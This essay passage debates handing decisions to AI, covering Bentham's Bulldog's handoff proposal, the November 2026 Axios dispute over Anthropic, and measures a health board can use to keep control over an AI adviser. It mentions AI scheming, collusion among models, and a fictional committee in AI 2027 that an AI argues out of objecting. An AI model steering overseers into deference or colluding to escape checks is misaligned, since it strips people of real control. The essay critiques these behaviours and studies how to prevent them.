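The opposite position is that people should eventually stop making the most important decisions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) argues that AI could be more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the transition to advanced AI might go.

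The AI in this proposal would study moral philosophy and change its mind when it met a good argument, instead of just copying today's values. If there are moral truths, it would try to find and act on them. If there aren't, it would weigh moral theories by how many people would accept each after careful reflection. Bentham's Bulldog points out that almost every past society did things that now look monstrous, and thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception.

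The essay proposes handing over power only after there is strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, that it is good at philosophy, that its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, and that it won't lock in its current values. The AI should also have proved itself on smaller decisions, such as running a company. If the handoff comes early, people should ideally have a legal way to reverse it.

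Many people would accept all of this and still want a human veto. Bentham's Bulldog replies that letting an amateur veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve them. People might also reject the advice they most need, because they tend to correct the moral errors they don't mind correcting and keep the ones they are most reluctant to give up. For example, an AI probably couldn't persuade people to take the suffering of wild animals seriously.

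The chess comparison leaves out the main difficulty with goals, which is that people can disagree about them. The amateur and Carlsen both want to win, and they will agree afterwards about who did. Two health boards can accept every forecast and still want different things, so a veto may reflect different aims rather than worse judgement. The argument about rejected advice also falls short, because people would reject an AI's advice if it had gone badly wrong about ethics too, so their rejection alone doesn't show which side is mistaken.

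The reply to this is that people should first check whether the AI is good at ethics, which Bentham's Bulldog suggests doing by surveying philosophers and designing philosophy tests. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast discussion of the proposal, the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that having AI systems repeatedly evaluate their own philosophy would work well enough. The speakers also discussed whether people could recognise superhuman philosophy at all, since it would be beyond their own competence. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model has a milder form of this problem. When E is close to zero, nobody can measure α.

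Another objection would apply even if the AI were right about everything. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks what democracy would mean in a civilisation whose direction people no longer choose, and when most of humanity is supposed to have consented to it. Bentham's Bulldog anticipates this objection and replies that voters already hand power to representatives. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election, and they usually understand roughly what those representatives are doing. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that future digital minds could vastly outnumber people, so keeping decisions in human hands might disenfranchise far more beings than it protects. That argument depends on whether such minds will exist and have interests, which is very uncertain, and it has little bearing on a vote about waiting lists.

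If AI authorised the goals, one reason to separate the adviser from the executor would disappear, because biased advice would have no human decision to distort. The incentive to choose easy targets would remain. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a kind of separation as a safeguard against power grabs. Governments could require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan before handing anything over, while investigators check for collusion. This would help more against a company that had built its own interests into its model than against mistakes that all the models share.

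### The dispute of November 2026

In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources described a consensus among some employees that people will hand over authority, and in many cases should. She also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills noted that he had also described many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

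Mills presented this as a split within the industry. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither had named Anthropic. Castro (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

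Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should surrender free will to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks more autonomy is often desirable when it completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

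Outsiders disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Being Against Handoverism* that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for a handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and pointed to more explicit statements by other company leaders. Lovely (2026) objected in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody had voted to build machines that replace people in the first place.

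The report and the denial can both be accurate, because some employees may hold a view that their chief executive rejects. Handing over "some decision-making power" is also much less drastic than surrendering free will. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task resembles the one between authorisation and execution. A hospital would find his distinction hard to apply, since deciding which patients to operate on first is both a life-critical task and a question about goals.

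"Human control" can also describe arrangements as different as the child king's rule and a health board that has approved every recommendation for three years. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said in a lecture that many in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of companies and governing bodies because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts that opposing a handover amounts to a plan. He thinks most AI companies know how unwelcome a handover is but have nothing better to offer, and the only alternative he considers no worse is not to build superintelligent AI.

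### More than a signature

A good adviser could help a health board vote better, even if larger questions about the future of civilisation remain unsettled. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative note based on a couple of days' work, drafts guidelines for an AI that acts as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It mainly suggests that the AI should ask, before an important decision, whether the person is going about it in the right way.

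In one invented case, the chief executive of an AI company asks whether to pause development because the safety team can't rule out that a new model is deceptive. The ideal adviser suggests options between pausing and carrying on, such as a 90-day pause with criteria for resuming. It also asks what evidence would justify a pause and whether the chief executive should decide alone. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly went straight to a detailed analysis of the company's strategy instead. In another case, an executive who must divide up computing power insists on deciding that day. The adviser recommends more for safety research and admits that this is partly for society's benefit. When the executive disagrees, it explains why it still holds its view, then helps anyway.

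An adviser like that would be better for the board than one that agrees with everything. But an adviser that decides which questions deserve more time, or which ethical points to raise, has influence of its own, as the note's warning against pushing an agenda implies. The board should therefore set the rules for its own decisions rather than leave them to the adviser.

The board should start by hearing from somebody who disagrees. A board that sees only one recommendation can judge it only by what its members happen to know. As in a debate, a critic can point members to the weakest figure, which raises E without requiring anyone to redo the analysis. The critics should include patients and hospital staff, since another leading model may have missed the same things.

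Members also need time to use what they hear. If an 80-page recommendation arrives on Tuesday for a vote on Thursday, they may be able to check only two or three numbers. With a month, staff could phone a sample of people on the waiting list and ask other regions how many people came to their screening programmes. This is slow, but the board would need to do it only for decisions about goals, perhaps once or twice a year.

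Members could rank the options in writing before they read the recommendation, much as participants in the donation experiment named an amount before their chat. Over the years, this would show who was deciding. Suppose the board followed the adviser in all of its last 20 decisions, and members had already preferred the same option in 12. Those 12 reveal little about who decided. Members changed their minds in the other eight, and auditors could ask why. Learning that only 55% of people came for screening last time would be a good reason, but if members changed their minds because the adviser is usually right, then the adviser made the decision.

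The board also has to be able to test the adviser's reasons. "Screening best reflects your values" gives members nothing to check, but the adviser could say what would change its recommendation. For example, screening adds more years of life than clinics in the poorest districts as long as attendance stays above 48%. If attendance matches last time's 55%, screening would add about 2,060 years and the clinics 1,800, so the board should prefer the clinics only if it thinks a year of life in the poorest districts counts for at least 15% more than an average year in the region. Staff can investigate the attendance figure, and members can debate whether those districts should get that much extra weight.

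Auditors could find out how closely members read such advice by planting mistakes in it. With the board's consent, they might change one important figure in each of ten practice papers and count how many errors members catch. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. If members caught two of the ten errors, E would be about 0.2 for questions of fact, and the board would know that it was mostly taking the adviser's word.

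Finally, the board must be able to reject a recommendation, which depends partly on what happens if it does. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed boss accepts almost any recommendation because the alternative is doing nothing. Suppose instead that last year's goal stays in force until the board adopts a new one, and that it is worth 60% of the best option. The board should then reject an unchecked recommendation unless it expects α to be above 0.6. The board will approve the recommendation if refusing would leave the booking system with no goal and the hospitals with no timetable.

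Members shouldn't have to win an argument with the adviser either. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a committee in the fictional scenario AI 2027 that formally oversees a group of superintelligent systems. Whenever the members objected, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong and they eventually agreed, so they have stopped objecting. Deferring in this way may be reasonable on a question of fact, but a board that cares more about pain now than about longer lives later hasn't made an error, and it should be able to refuse for that reason alone. The booking software could enforce this by not moving money towards a new goal until the board has recorded its vote.
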